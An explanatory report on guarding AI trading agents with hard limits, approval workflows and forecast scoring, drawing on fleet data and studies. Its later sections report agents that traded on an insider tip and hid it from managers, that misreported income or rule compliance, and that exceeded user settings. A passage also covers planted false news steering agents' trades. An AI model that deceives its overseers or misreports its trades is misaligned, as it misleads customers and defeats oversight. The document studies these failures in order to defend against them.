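An agent can get around a cap on order size by accident. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that rejects an order for 60 units but accepts six orders for 10 units each. A cap on total exposure closes this gap only if it also counts orders that haven't filled yet, as FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024) recommends. Otherwise the agent could send the same $2,000 order five times before the first one fills.

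FIA, a trade association for the futures industry, recommends blocking orders for anything that has no size limit yet, so that a forgotten setting doesn't leave the agent unrestricted. It also recommends a control that switches a strategy off after a set number of repeated trades and keeps it off until a person turns it back on. This control would probably have stopped Knight Capital's runaway software much sooner.

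Price bands need an up-to-date reference price. If a takeover offer lifts Halden from $50 to $59 and the software still uses $50 as the reference, it will reject a sensible sale. FIA warns that bands can become too narrow in thinly traded or turbulent markets, which is when a customer may most want to sell.

A stop switch has to cancel waiting orders as well as block new ones. Revoking an agent's access at Interactive Brokers only blocks new orders. But automatic cancellation carries a risk, because some exchanges cancel all of a trader's waiting orders when the connection drops, and those can include the stop order that protects a position.

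Options need a different kind of limit because a small order can carry a large loss. A put option gives its owner the right to sell 100 shares at a fixed price. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) describes an agent that sells a put at $100 and buys another at $95 as protection, collecting $1 a share overall. It can lose at most $400. If it leaves out the second put, it can lose $9,900 even though it trades fewer contracts. A limit on the largest possible loss would block this order, but a cap on the number of contracts would let it through.

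Of the 22 options systems in the study that can place orders, only ten enforce any limit outside the model before an order goes out, and only four enforce a maximum loss. Research code has even less protection. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reports that none of seven published trading agents enforces a stop or a position limit outside the model. As published, none of the seven can send orders, so anyone who connects one to a broker has to add the limits.

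### Asking the agent to follow a rule

It is much easier to write "never put more than a fifth of the account into one company" in the prompt than to build a program that enforces it. Models often follow such instructions, but not reliably enough to protect an account.

In *ReguSim*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave models the rules of a simulated market and used software to check every order against them. On average, the software rejected 8.9% of GPT-6 Astra's orders, 11.5% of Claude Fable's and 18.9% of Kimi K3's. Most of the rejected orders broke a market rule, though some failed because the account lacked the cash or shares. The original prompts left out some of the information the software used, but adding it made little difference to the rejection rates, which were then 7.8% for Astra and 12.3% for Fable.

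A model can also break a rule that it has cited. In an earlier run, a DeepSeek model wrote that a stock's price had risen 15.4%, far beyond the market's 10% daily limit. It then tried to sell 900 shares at that price and wrote that the order complied with all the rules.

TradeGauntlet compared a reminder with an enforced limit. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 acted as market makers, which offer to buy and sell the same asset at slightly different prices. The only violations were trades a model made with itself. Without a reminder or a limit, Sonnet made such trades in 10 of 30 sessions. A one-sentence reminder reduced that to 2 of 30, and software that rejected these orders necessarily reduced it to zero.

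The enforced limits cut Sonnet's completed trading by about 15%, mostly because of a separate rule on how many prices it could quote at once. The reminder didn't measurably reduce Sonnet's trading, but it reduced Haiku's by about a fifth without a detectable benefit, since Haiku rarely traded with itself anyway. So a reminder can be worth having, but a customer can't assume it's harmless.

Agents can also mistake a limit in a prompt for a target. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*, found that some agents told to "allocate up to 33%" kept rebalancing towards that figure. *Beyond Forecasting* reports that the agents in *Prediction Arena* frequently ignored risk guidance in their prompts, while the enforced 15% cap held.

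Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026), in *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance*, describe a stricter design in which the model can propose an action but cannot execute it. The model first specifies the exact action, including the asset, the amount and the recipient. Separate software then checks the proposal against the agent's current permissions and issues an approval that expires soon, works once and covers only that exact action. The software that executes the order checks the approval again. If an order for 40 shares has become an order for 400 in the meantime, the approval no longer matches and the order fails.

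Researchers tested three designs on 36 unauthorised actions and 8 valid ones. With no independent checks, all 36 unauthorised actions went through. With ordinary checks inside the agent's own workflow, 20 went through, including second uses of an old approval and changes made after the check. With the separated design, none did. All three designs accepted the 8 valid actions. The tests used no language model, and the researchers wrote both the software and the test cases, so these counts don't estimate how often the design would stop a real agent.

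### 3,505 vaults with real money

DX Research Group (DXRG), a lab that builds trading agents, has run two large fleets of them. T.J. describes both in the lab's September 2026 paper. The first fleet, DX Terminal Pro, traded real money for 21 days from 26 February 2026. Users put the cryptocurrency ether into 3,505 accounts called vaults, and only the agents could choose what to buy and sell. The agents all ran on the same Qwen model and traded 12 memecoins, which are coins based mostly on jokes and internet trends.

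The vaults had hard limits. Barton and colleagues explain that software outside the model capped the size of each trade, allowed only the listed coins and rejected trades whose price had moved too far. The agent's credentials let it swap coins but not withdraw money or change its own settings.

Most users still lost money. The median vault returned 49.2% of what was put in, and 16.2% of vaults made a profit. Each trade cost 2.3% in fees, so buying and then selling a coin used up about 4.5% of the money. In total, users withdrew 92% as much ether as they deposited, which suggests that the larger vaults did better or left much of their money untraded.

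In one hour on 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults bought the same coin. A limit on each vault couldn't prevent this, because each purchase could be within its vault's limits.

### A later fleet with mostly simulated trades

The second fleet, DXAP, started in June 2026, and the paper covers it up to 15 August. Users created 500 to 599 agents, about 100 of which were active at a time. The agents traded perpetual futures, mostly in simulated $10,000 accounts at live prices, though a few accounts used real money. The simulation left out some real costs, such as the worse prices that larger orders get, so its results are probably too favourable.

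Even so, the fleet had lost $217,000 by 26 July. It would have lost $148,000 without fees, so fees explain only about a third of the loss. T.J. found no sign that either fleet could predict the direction of prices. About 77,000 trading signals did no better than chance, and agents that did well in one period were no more likely to do well in the next.

Over four days in August, the agents made money on 41% of their 353 completed trades, against 50% for a sample of retail traders on the same exchange. This 9-point gap could be chance. The standard error would be about 2.6 points if the trades were independent, but trades on the same day tend to win or lose together. By the paper's estimate, intervals that ignore this are about 2.5 times too narrow. After that correction, the gap is only about 1.4 standard errors. The retail traders also came from a leaderboard, so they may be better than average.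 The fleet's losses over seven weeks are stronger evidence that it had no edge.

The agents' use of leverage is a clearer failure. DXRG sorted 6,400 closed positions into six equal groups by how much the market had moved in the previous 24 hours.

| Typical hourly price move | Median leverage | Positions liquidated | Median return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31% | 5× | 0.7% | −0.11% |
| 0.49% | 5× | 2.2% | −0.34% |
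| 0.70% | 5× | 4.6% | −0.45% |
| 0.94% | 5× | 3.9% | −0.49% |
| 1.22% | 5× | 3.6% | −0.55% |
| 1.75% | 5× | 4.3% | −0.98% |

An exchange liquidates a position, or forcibly closes it, when losses have used up most of the money backing it. If hourly moves are independent, a typical daily move is about 1.5% in the calmest group of markets and 8.6% in the most volatile. At a leverage of 5, those moves produce gains or losses of about 8% and 43% of the money backing the position. The agents used the same leverage in both groups, and their positions tended to be larger in the more volatile markets.

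Liquidations accounted for 74% of the fleet's gross losses, and 62% of liquidations came from momentum agents set to the highest trading frequency. These agents held about 11% of the positions, and the exchange liquidated roughly 18% of those, compared with just over 1% of the rest. Momentum agents with a lower frequency setting had no liquidations in 411 positions. Users chose their own settings, so the frequency setting may not be the whole cause, but a broker could still have capped leverage for this group without knowing the agents' forecasts.

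### Two attempts to prevent liquidations

DXRG first tried to change the agents' behaviour through the prompt, which told them to work out and state how far the price could move against them before liquidation. They did so for 45% of new positions but did not change their position sizes. The exchange liquidated 5.8% of the positions where the agent had stated the distance and 1.2% of those where it hadn't. According to T.J., this is because agents tended to state the distance when they were already trading aggressively, so stating it probably didn't cause the extra liquidations.

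Fixed exit orders did much better. DXRG compared positions with and without a bracket, a pair of orders that closes a position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain. The bracket improved the average result by 39 basis points per position (interval 21 to 57). About 60% of the improvement came from positions that would otherwise have ended in liquidation, because the 2% loss limit closed them long before that point.

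The bracket still didn't make the fleet profitable. DXRG tested 16 exit rules, and even the best lost 9.5 basis points per position on average. This isn't surprising for agents with no edge. If the price is equally likely to move either way at each step, a position will reach the 4% gain before the 2% loss one time in three. The expected result is then

1/3 × 4% − 2/3 × 2% = 0

before costs. Any profit has to come from forecasts that beat those odds.

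The bracket also has to reach the market. In one 48-hour period, agents opened 35 positions, but a software quota blocked the protective orders for 24 of them, leaving those positions at full risk without a stop. T.J. recommends sending the position and its protection as a single order, so that neither can go through without the other.

### When limits cause losses

A stop can sell just before the price recovers. In DXAP's most volatile markets, the price could move nearly 2% in an ordinary hour, so a 2% stop would often have closed a position on routine movement. But widening the stop for the most volatile quarter of positions made results worse, by 69 basis points on average.

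The danger is greater when many agents have similar stops. Wang and Saxena simulated a market in which hundreds of agents traded one stock, with behavior based on decisions that three language models had made in earlier tests. They shocked the market with a fake headline, steady selling or a crash like the one in 2010. When each agent had a stop that sold its shares after a 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks. Each round of sales triggered the next, much as happened with portfolio insurance in 1987.

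A limit that stopped the agents from trading after the same loss, but did not sell their shares, avoided this collapse. When Wang and Saxena combined this limit with an automatic ten-minute freeze after sharp falls, the agents no longer made the simulated 2010 crash worse. Without these limits, 400 agents running on DeepSeek had deepened the crash from 9.2% to 17.3%.

In the simulation, halts did not trap customers in a falling share, as some might worry they would. When true news cut the stock's value by 8%, agents without limits sold so heavily that the price fell about 10% below its new value. Their owners ended up 4 to 6 percentage points worse off than if they had held. With the limits, the price settled almost exactly at the new value.

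That result depends on the price settling within the simulated hour. If Halden's business is failing and its shares fall for weeks, a halted agent will keep holding them unless someone steps in. A sensible halt would block the agent and alert the customer, who could still sell by hand. She needs to be reachable, and she shouldn't have to approve sales every hour. But even in calm conditions, the simulated freeze halted 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times an hour and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. A looser threshold reduced these rates to 0.2 and 1.5.

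How much a limit protects users also depends on who sets it. Vault users could cap each trade at anything from 5% to 100% of their money and accept a price up to 50% worse than expected, so those who chose the highest values got very little protection from either limit. The sliders could also give users a false sense of security. In DXAP, users could set how often their agents should trade, but the agents routinely exceeded that setting when the written strategy called for more trades.

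Vault users who gave specific instructions, such as when to exit, made a profit 4.2 times as often as those who just asked the agent to outperform or pick winners. The more specific users may have known more about trading, so this doesn't prove that better instructions would have helped the others. But it suggests that the people who most need protection are the least likely to set a useful limit.

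Brokers can help by setting some limits that customers can't loosen. They could, for example, ban the sale of uncovered options, where the seller holds nothing to cover the possible loss, because with some options that loss has no upper bound. Wang and Saxena found that agents could incur an unlimited loss through six of the eight broker interfaces they examined. The broker Alpaca lets agents submit options orders without confirmation, but it rejects every customer's orders to sell uncovered options, so an agent can't sell them even if the user allows it.

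## Checking a forecast before the order is sent

An order for $2,000 of Halden shares can pass every hard limit even if the agent based its forecast on last year's results. To catch that mistake, the software has to check the forecast as well as the order. It can run four checks before it sends the order.

| Check | What it costs | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Are the data current, and does a second source confirm the main news? | A second data feed and sometimes a wait | Two sources that repeat the same false report |
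| How far is the forecast from the market price, and what explains the gap? | Little computing, but it can hold back the best trades | Errors that leave the forecast close to the price |
| Does the forecast survive reruns and the removal of the main headline? | From a few cents to a few dollars per trade | A mistake that the model makes every time |
| Does the order match the stated reason and the customer's instructions? | Almost nothing if the instructions are precise | A bad reason, faithfully carried out |

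### Checking the data and the gap from the price

For Halden, the software could require a share price less than a minute old, results dated this morning and a sales figure that matches the company's own filing. The filing is a better second source than another news site, which may have copied its figure from the first. If any of these items is missing, the software should hold the order rather than fill in a default value.

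The agent's stored notes need dates too. T.J. describes an agent in the DXAP fleet that ran 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy its user had deleted and was still citing that strategy three weeks later.

A second source is worth paying for because false news can change agents' trades. In one experiment described by Ren and colleagues, 69% of false news items reached the agent's decision and about 27% changed the trade. The researchers designed these items to fool the agents, so ordinary rumours would probably do less damage.

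The next check compares the forecast with the market price. Blending the two already shrinks a large gap but doesn't reveal its cause. Suppose the agent gives Halden a 90% chance of reaching $52 first, when the share price implies about 50%. The software could then require the agent to explain why other traders might not have reacted yet, such as an announcement from the last few minutes. "Sales beat estimates" is a poor explanation several hours after the results came out.

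A language model can always write a plausible reason, so the customer should list the acceptable reasons in advance and have software verify them, for example by reading the timestamp on the announcement. This check would have helped with Raven-Agent's oil trade, where a 47-point gap from the market price was a good reason to look up the current price of oil.

### Rerunning the forecast

If the agent recommends buying Halden on one run and avoiding it on the next, the customer shouldn't rely much on either answer. T.J. replayed 280 market situations three times each with models that had to pick a trade. Claude Fable 5 changed the coin or the direction of the trade in 35% of the situations, and two Qwen models did so in roughly 90% to 95%.

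Rerunning a forecast can expose a trade that depends on luck, but it can't show that a stable forecast is right. In T.J.'s test, the trades that changed between runs did no worse than the ones that stayed the same, because the models' choices were about as good as chance either way. Ren and colleagues describe a study with more than 4,700 reruns of financial tasks, in which small models gave nearly identical answers on every run but were right only 20% to 42% of the time.

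The customer also has to decide how much agreement to require. Suppose she runs the forecast five times and trades only if all five runs return "buy". An agent that picks "buy" or "don't buy" at random passes about 3% of the time, while one that answers "buy" on 90% of runs passes 59% of the time. If four out of five are enough, these figures rise to 19% and 92%.

In T.J.'s main replay, a decision cost about 2 cents with one of the Qwen models and 49 cents with Claude Fable 5. Five extra runs would therefore cost about 10 cents with the Qwen model or about $2.45 with Claude Fable 5. The Halden trade had an expected gain of $12 even if the 60% forecast was right, so five extra runs with Claude Fable 5 would use up about a fifth of that gain.

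Some of the reruns should leave out the headline that the agent gives as its main reason. If the average forecast drops from 60% to 50%, the trade depends on that headline, and the customer should check that it is true. If the forecast stays at 60%, the headline wasn't the real reason. She can test analysts' ratings the same way, since Ren and colleagues cite a study in which models largely copied the rating in a report, even when it was fake.

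### Checking the finished order

If the agent forecasts that Halden shares will rise to $52 within a month, it should buy the shares, not sell them or buy an option that expires on Friday. Ordinary software can check that the company, direction and holding period in the order match the forecast, and then that the order follows the customer's instructions.

Vague instructions are harder to check. Software can enforce "no tobacco companies" with a list, but "avoid anything too risky" leaves the customer's intention open to interpretation. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert of FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, lists agents that exceed a user's "actual or intended scope and authority" among the main risks for brokers.

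Software can also look for orders likely to end badly. T.J. tested this on 6,390 closed positions from the DXAP fleet, 205 of which had ended in liquidation. A small language model read the information the agent had seen, then the agent's order. A statistical program then used the model's internal activity to estimate the risk of liquidation.

When limited to flagging 10% of the orders, the program caught 71 of the 205 later liquidations. Flagging orders at random would have caught about 20. A simpler version that used 25 ordinary facts about the situation caught 57, so those facts provided most of the improvement over chance. The better version still missed 134 liquidations, and about eight out of nine of its flags were false alarms.

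T.J. calls this result provisional, and the improvement over the simple facts was barely distinguishable from chance. The improvement appeared only after the model had read the order, so this method can screen a finished order but can't warn the agent earlier. The method also predicts liquidations, not whether the forecast is right. Liquidations depend heavily on leverage, so a leverage cap would be a simpler first step.

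### How much time approval takes

The customer can also check orders herself, as Robinhood's simpler version requires by default. Suppose she spends three minutes on each trade, enough to read the news, look up the price and compare the order with the agent's reason. The table applies that time to four levels of trading from the live tests. The first two come from T.J.'s counts of completed orders and active accounts, so they are rough averages.

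| Agent | Trades per day | Reviewing every trade | Reviewing one trade in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average DXAP agent | About 2 | 6 minutes | Under 1 minute |
| Average DX Terminal Pro vault | About 4 | 12 minutes | About 1 minute |
| Claude Opus 4.5 on Kalshi | About 16 | 47 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Qwen in one Alpha Arena contest | About 100 | 5 hours | 30 minutes |

Many people could manage 12 minutes a day, but few would spend five hours supervising a $10,000 account. Crypto markets also never close, so if an agent trades evenly around the clock, a third of its requests will come during its user's eight hours of sleep.

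Waiting for approval can use up the edge. Suppose the agent's 60% forecast for Halden is right, so the shares are worth 40 cents more than their price. As other traders react to the results, half of the remaining gap closes every hour. After t hours, the expected profit on 40 shares, after trading costs of 10 cents a share, is

40 × (0.40 × 0.5^t − 0.10)

The trade is worth $12 if made immediately, $4 after one hour and nothing after two. A limit order at $50.05 stops the customer from paying more than she planned, but it won't fill if the price has already risen above that. It will fill if bad news has pushed the price down, so the orders that fill after a late approval will tend to be the worse trades.

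Delaying an order to check the forecast reduces returns only if the forecast contains information that other traders haven't used yet. In *LiveTradeBench*, delaying the agents' stock trades by two days slightly improved their average return, so there would have been time to review them.

Reviewing only exceptions saves the reviewer most of the work. The software could hold an order for approval if it fails one of the four checks, involves a company the agent hasn't traded before, or is much larger than usual. An order that looks normal but is based on a bad forecast will still go through.

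The third option is to approve a plan in advance. For example, the customer could let the agent buy up to $2,000 of stock in any of ten named companies within an hour of good results, at most three times a week, with exits 4% above and below the purchase price. She could review the plan for ten minutes every Sunday, and its trades wouldn't have to wait for her. The plan can't cover events she didn't think of, so it should expire after a week, and the agent should ask her to approve any trade outside it. For most small accounts, approving a plan and a few exceptions is probably a better use of the customer's time than approving every trade.

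### 711 warnings at Citigroup

An approval step is useful only if the person reads what she is approving. On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units instead of the box for their value. This created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

Two UK regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), investigated. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) explains that the trader did check the order's value on the screen. But the price feed behind that figure was down, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the expected $58 million. Other boxes on the same screen showed the correct value, but the trader didn't look at them.

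The software then displayed 711 warnings in a single pop-up, with only the first 18 visible. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without scrolling through the rest. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), the warning about the order's total size was at the bottom of the list. It gave no amount because the software couldn't calculate one without the price feed. A second pop-up showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

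The total had fallen from $444 billion because 65 of the 711 messages were hard blocks, which the trader couldn't override. Other automatic controls stopped or suspended most of the remaining orders. Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion of shares in the 14 minutes before the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the rest. It lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it about £62 million in total.

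Two monitoring teams also failed to stop the sale. One was covering for absent colleagues and didn't pass on 284 alerts about large orders. The other team's system had filtered out most of the alerts, and the team didn't e-mail colleagues until 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of such orders since 2013, but the London desk had none. The FCA concluded that this block would have prevented the accident. When a customer approves her agent's trades, the screen should show a few numbers she can judge at a glance, such as "$20,000, ten times your usual order". If the software can't calculate the value, it should block the order without offering an override.

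### Approving too much and trusting too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct mistakes when doing so took extra effort or when they had a more favourable view of AI. Rejecting a trade should therefore be as easy as approving it. If "approve" takes one tap and "reject" requires a written reason, the customer will probably approve more bad trades.

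Repetition makes careful review harder. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both consider approval fatigue a central weakness, because people who see many requests begin to approve them without looking. It also cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users more often let agents act without approval but also interrupt them more often. These users may be moving their attention to where it is more useful. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that reviewers can become overloaded long before anything visibly goes wrong.

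*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that supervising an automated system also weakens the skills a supervisor needs. A customer who hasn't analysed a company herself for a year may not notice that Halden's agent has confused quarterly sales with annual sales. The software can test her attention by occasionally showing her a fake order with an obvious mistake, such as 400 shares instead of 40. If she approves it, she is no longer reading the requests carefully, and the software can discard the order.

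People also reject good algorithms. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster. They had seen it make mistakes, and they forgave the human's mistakes more easily. In a later study, people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

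A customer could likewise reject her agent's next trade because the last three lost money, although three losses are weak evidence about its skill. At present, approving too many trades is probably a greater danger than rejecting too many, since live tests have found little evidence that agents' forecasts are good. But rejecting sound advice will cost more if the forecasts improve, and cancelling a sensible exit order can already be expensive.

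### Why the agent's explanation isn't enough

An agent's explanation can make the review of its trade worse if it is convincing, even though reading it is the easiest way to review the trade. Luo and colleagues gave four models 256 orders to review, half of them unacceptable, that an older DeepSeek model had written in their simulated market. The table shows the share of unacceptable orders that each model approved.

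| Reviewing model | Saw the rules, account and order | Also saw the trader's explanation | Also received an instruction to check explicitly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable | 6.2% | 14.8% | 1.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.9% | 14.8% | 12.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.5% | 18.3% | 15.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 20.3% | 17.6% | 17.0% |

Seeing the first model's explanation more than doubled Claude Fable's error rate, and an instruction to check the order brought it down to 2 of 128. For the other three models, the changes could be due to chance. All the unacceptable orders that the models approved exceeded the account's cash, holdings or borrowing limit. Ordinary software can check those limits reliably, so a second model is more useful for interpreting vague instructions, preferably before it sees the first model's explanation.

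An explanation can also be wrong about how the agent reached its decision. Ren and colleagues cite tests on financial classification tasks in which models' accounts of which inputs mattered didn't match the inputs that drove their answers.

In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) asked two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". When he later asked which one they had chosen, their answers were spread across all ten. The text they had processed was the same in every run and contained no choice, so the answers couldn't have been recalled from it. Once a choice was part of the conversation, the models wrote explanations to fit it. A trading agent can likewise decide to buy Halden and only then produce a sensible reason, without any intention to mislead.

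### The insider-trading experiment

In 2023, researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reported a test in which GPT-4 played an AI trader at a fictional investment firm that badly needed better results. A colleague told it about a merger that wasn't yet public, and the scenario made clear that its managers disapproved of insider trading. Live Science's *ChatGPT will lie, cheat and use insider trading when under pressure* reports that GPT-4 traded on the tip about 75% of the time. It usually hid the real reason from its manager, and when it lied, it stuck to the lie about 90% of the time. Discouraging illegal trades in the prompt reduced the behaviour but never eliminated it.

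GPT-4 is now very old, but newer models have behaved similarly in versions of the same scenario. *When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested seven freely downloadable models from the Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek families. Working alone, the models traded on the tip in 35.4% of runs. Teams of three, in which one agent gathered information, one recommended a strategy and one decided, did so in 68.2%. In both settings, about 91% of the reports on these trades hid or misrepresented the role of the tip.

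These averages include results from prompts that told the models to pursue profit ruthlessly, so they aren't directly comparable with GPT-4's 75%. The models are also weaker than the leading ones of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which may behave differently. But the results are a good reason not to count a second agent on the same team as an independent reviewer.

Training can help. Onyame and colleagues trained the models on general examples of honesty that included no insider trading, and then used a smaller honest model to guide their answers. Agents working in teams traded on the tip, hid it and kept hiding it when questioned in 15% of runs, down from 62%.

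Researchers disagree about whether to call this behaviour deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that the model may think it is playing a dishonest character in a story. Shkolnikov raises a similar objection because the prompt supplies both the role and the goal. But he also found that Gemma's preference for hiding the tip was 33 percentage points stronger when the manager didn't already know about it, and Qwen's was 13 points stronger. So the chance to mislead her affected the models' answers, although the size of the effect depended heavily on how he worded the question.

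The distinction matters less to a customer, because a false report misleads her whether the agent is lying or playing a part. In all these experiments, the tip was in the text the agent received, so a manager who read a complete log of the agent's inputs would have found it even when the agent's report left it out.

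## Scoring forecasts and deciding when to delegate more

If the log that would have exposed the insider tip also holds every forecast the agent makes, the customer can score those forecasts and use the results to decide whether to give the agent more money or more discretion. For this she needs a forecast register, a file in which software records each forecast before anyone knows the outcome.

### What goes in the register

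An entry for Halden might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Will Halden trade at $52 before it trades at $48? |
| Horizon | One month; if it reaches neither, a closing price above $50 counts as yes |
| Probability | 60% |
| Market price | $50, which implies about 50% |
| Inputs | This morning's results, three news reports and the agent's stored notes, each with a timestamp |
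| Model version | Exact model name, prompt and settings |
| Order | None, because the blended forecast of 52% was below the 52.5% needed to break even |
| Approval | Not requested |

Software should write the entry, and neither the agent nor the customer should be able to edit it later. Agents can't be trusted to keep their own records. T.J. found agents in the DXAP fleet reporting income from funding, a regular payment between traders of perpetual futures, although their simulated exchange never paid any. The rules for US brokers' electronic records are a sensible model. Ren and colleagues explain that a broker must either use storage that nobody can overwrite or keep an audit trail that can restore an altered record.

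The Halden entry belongs in the register even though there was no trade. Suppose the agent makes 800 forecasts of 60% when prices imply 50%, and 480 (60%) come true. It trades on only 200 of them, of which 104 (52%) come true. A register of trades alone would make the agent's forecasts look barely better than market prices. The full register shows that the forecasts are well calibrated overall, but that the process of turning them into trades selects the worse ones. The trading threshold may favour the agent's largest errors, or its limit orders may fill mostly when bad news has pushed the price down.

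The untraded forecasts also add a lot of data. In one of DXRG's analyses, the agents had taken 916 positions but had 104,780 hours in which they could have traded one of the markets. T.J. treats results from the trades alone as descriptive, because the agents chose which cases to include.

Open positions need entries too, since an agent that sells its winners quickly and keeps its losers will look good if only closed trades count. The customer should also fix the list of questions in advance so that the agent can't skip the hard ones. For example, she could require a forecast after every earnings report from her 50 permitted companies.

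### Scoring against the market price

The Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome, works for the market's forecast as well as the agent's. For each entry, the software can calculate

advantage = price's squared error − agent's squared error

If Halden reaches $52 first, the advantage is 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. If it doesn't, the advantage is 0.25 − 0.36 = −0.11. When the true chance is 60%, the average advantage is 0.6 × 0.09 − 0.4 × 0.11 = 0.01.

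When the true chance is 55%, the agent's average advantage is zero. The agent was right that the shares were underpriced, but its forecast was too high by as much as the market price was too low. An advantage of zero therefore doesn't prove that the agent has no information, so it is worth also scoring the blended forecast, which at 55% would have an average advantage of 0.0025.

The market price used for comparison has to be the one available when the agent made its forecast. If the software uses that evening's closing price instead, the market's score will reflect news that arrived after the forecast.

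Profit should be scored separately from forecast accuracy, because a better forecast can still lead to a bad trade. Gu and colleagues give an example with three possible outcomes. The agent's probabilities are 61%, 39% and 0%, the prices are 10, 89 and 1 cents, and the true chances are 5%, 10% and 85%. The agent's forecast is badly wrong but has a better Brier score than the market's. If the agent buys the first outcome, where its probability is furthest from the price, it pays 10 cents for a contract worth 5.

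### How many forecasts it takes

Suppose the agent says 70% each time, and the customer suspects that only 60% of these forecasts come true. She wants at most a 5% chance of rejecting the claim if it is correct (a one-sided 5% test), and an 80% chance of rejecting it if the true rate is 60% (80% power). The number of independent forecasts she needs is

n = ((1.645 × √(0.7 × 0.3) + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.7 − 0.6))² ≈ 136

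The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve for 5% and 80%. She rejects the claim if 86 or fewer of the 136 forecasts come true.

A shorter record is easy to misread. With 20 forecasts, an agent whose true rate is 60% gets at least 14 right, or 70%, about a quarter of the time. Other comparisons need even more data:

| What she wants to establish | Independent forecasts needed |
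|---|---|
| A claimed 70% is really 60% | 136 |
| A claimed 65% is really 60% | 573 |
| An agent with a true rate of 60% does better than a coin flip | 153 |
| The same agent does better than the 52.5% that the Halden trade needs | 271 |

Forecasts made on the same day aren't independent, because a bad day for the market can sink all of them. If the agent makes m forecasts a day and their outcomes have a correlation of r, she has to multiply the sample size by

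1 + (m − 1) × r

With ten forecasts a day and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 2.8. The number of forecasts needed rises from 136 to about 380, which takes 38 trading days instead of 14.

The effect was much stronger in DXRG's data, where intervals were 2.5 times too narrow. Correcting for this would multiply the required sample size by 2.5², from 136 to 850. That is probably too many for one agent that forecasts 50 different companies, since DXRG's figure comes from a whole fleet trading the same coins. T.J. recommends counting market days instead of trades.

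Luck also makes it hard to compare two versions of an agent. DXRG once ran identical prompts side by side, and their results differed by about $3,500. Starting the same agent 15 minutes earlier or later could turn a loss of $88 into a gain of $21. A customer who wants to test a new prompt should first run two copies of the old one to see how much their results differ.

### Checking the score every day

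The sample-size formula assumes that she waits for all 136 outcomes and tests once, but few people with money at stake would wait that long. If she instead runs a standard two-sided test at ten evenly spaced points and stops as soon as the p-value drops below 0.05, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 19%. If she keeps adding outcomes and testing indefinitely, a false alarm is eventually certain.

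DXRG made this mistake. One of its p-values went from 0.0067 to 0.19 to 0.0277 as data arrived, so whether someone reported strong evidence or none would have depended on when they stopped.

A betting score solves this problem. The software starts with an imaginary $1 and bets it on each forecast in turn, at the market price. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that a full-Kelly bettor's money is multiplied by

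p / q if the event happens

(1 − p) / (1 − q) if it doesn't

where p is the forecast and q is the price. If the market price is right, the average multiplier is q × p/q + (1 − q) × (1 − p)/(1 − q) = 1, so the score has no tendency to grow. A result called Ville's inequality, which *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) uses for this kind of test, then limits the chance that the score *ever* reaches 20 to 1 in 20. The customer can look every hour, and the guarantee still holds.

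For forecasts of 60% at a price of 50%, each success multiplies the score by 1.2 and each failure by 0.8. If the 60% is right, the score takes about 150 forecasts on average to reach 20, though an unlucky run could take far longer. That is close to the 153 in the table, so she needs few, if any, extra forecasts to check continuously here.

The score penalizes overconfidence. If the true rate is 55%, the score doesn't grow, for the same reason a full-Kelly account wouldn't. Betting on the blended forecast fixes this, but if the blended forecast is 55%, the score takes about 600 forecasts to reach 20.

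She can keep a second score that tracks a bet against the agent. If she suspects that events the agent forecasts at 70% really happen 60% of the time, the software multiplies the score by 0.6/0.7 after each success and by 0.4/0.3 after each failure. If the agent's 70% is right, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If the true rate is 60%, the score reaches 20 after about 130 forecasts on average.

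*Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) warns that multiplying the scores is invalid when one forecast begins before the previous one has settled. For events that settle the same day, the software can average the day's multipliers and then multiply the daily averages. This stays valid even if all the day's forecasts fail together, but it is slow. With ten 60% forecasts a day, all calibrated and independent, the score would take about 80 days instead of 15 to reach 20. One-month forecasts like Halden's are slower still, because she would have to wait for each batch to settle before scoring the next.

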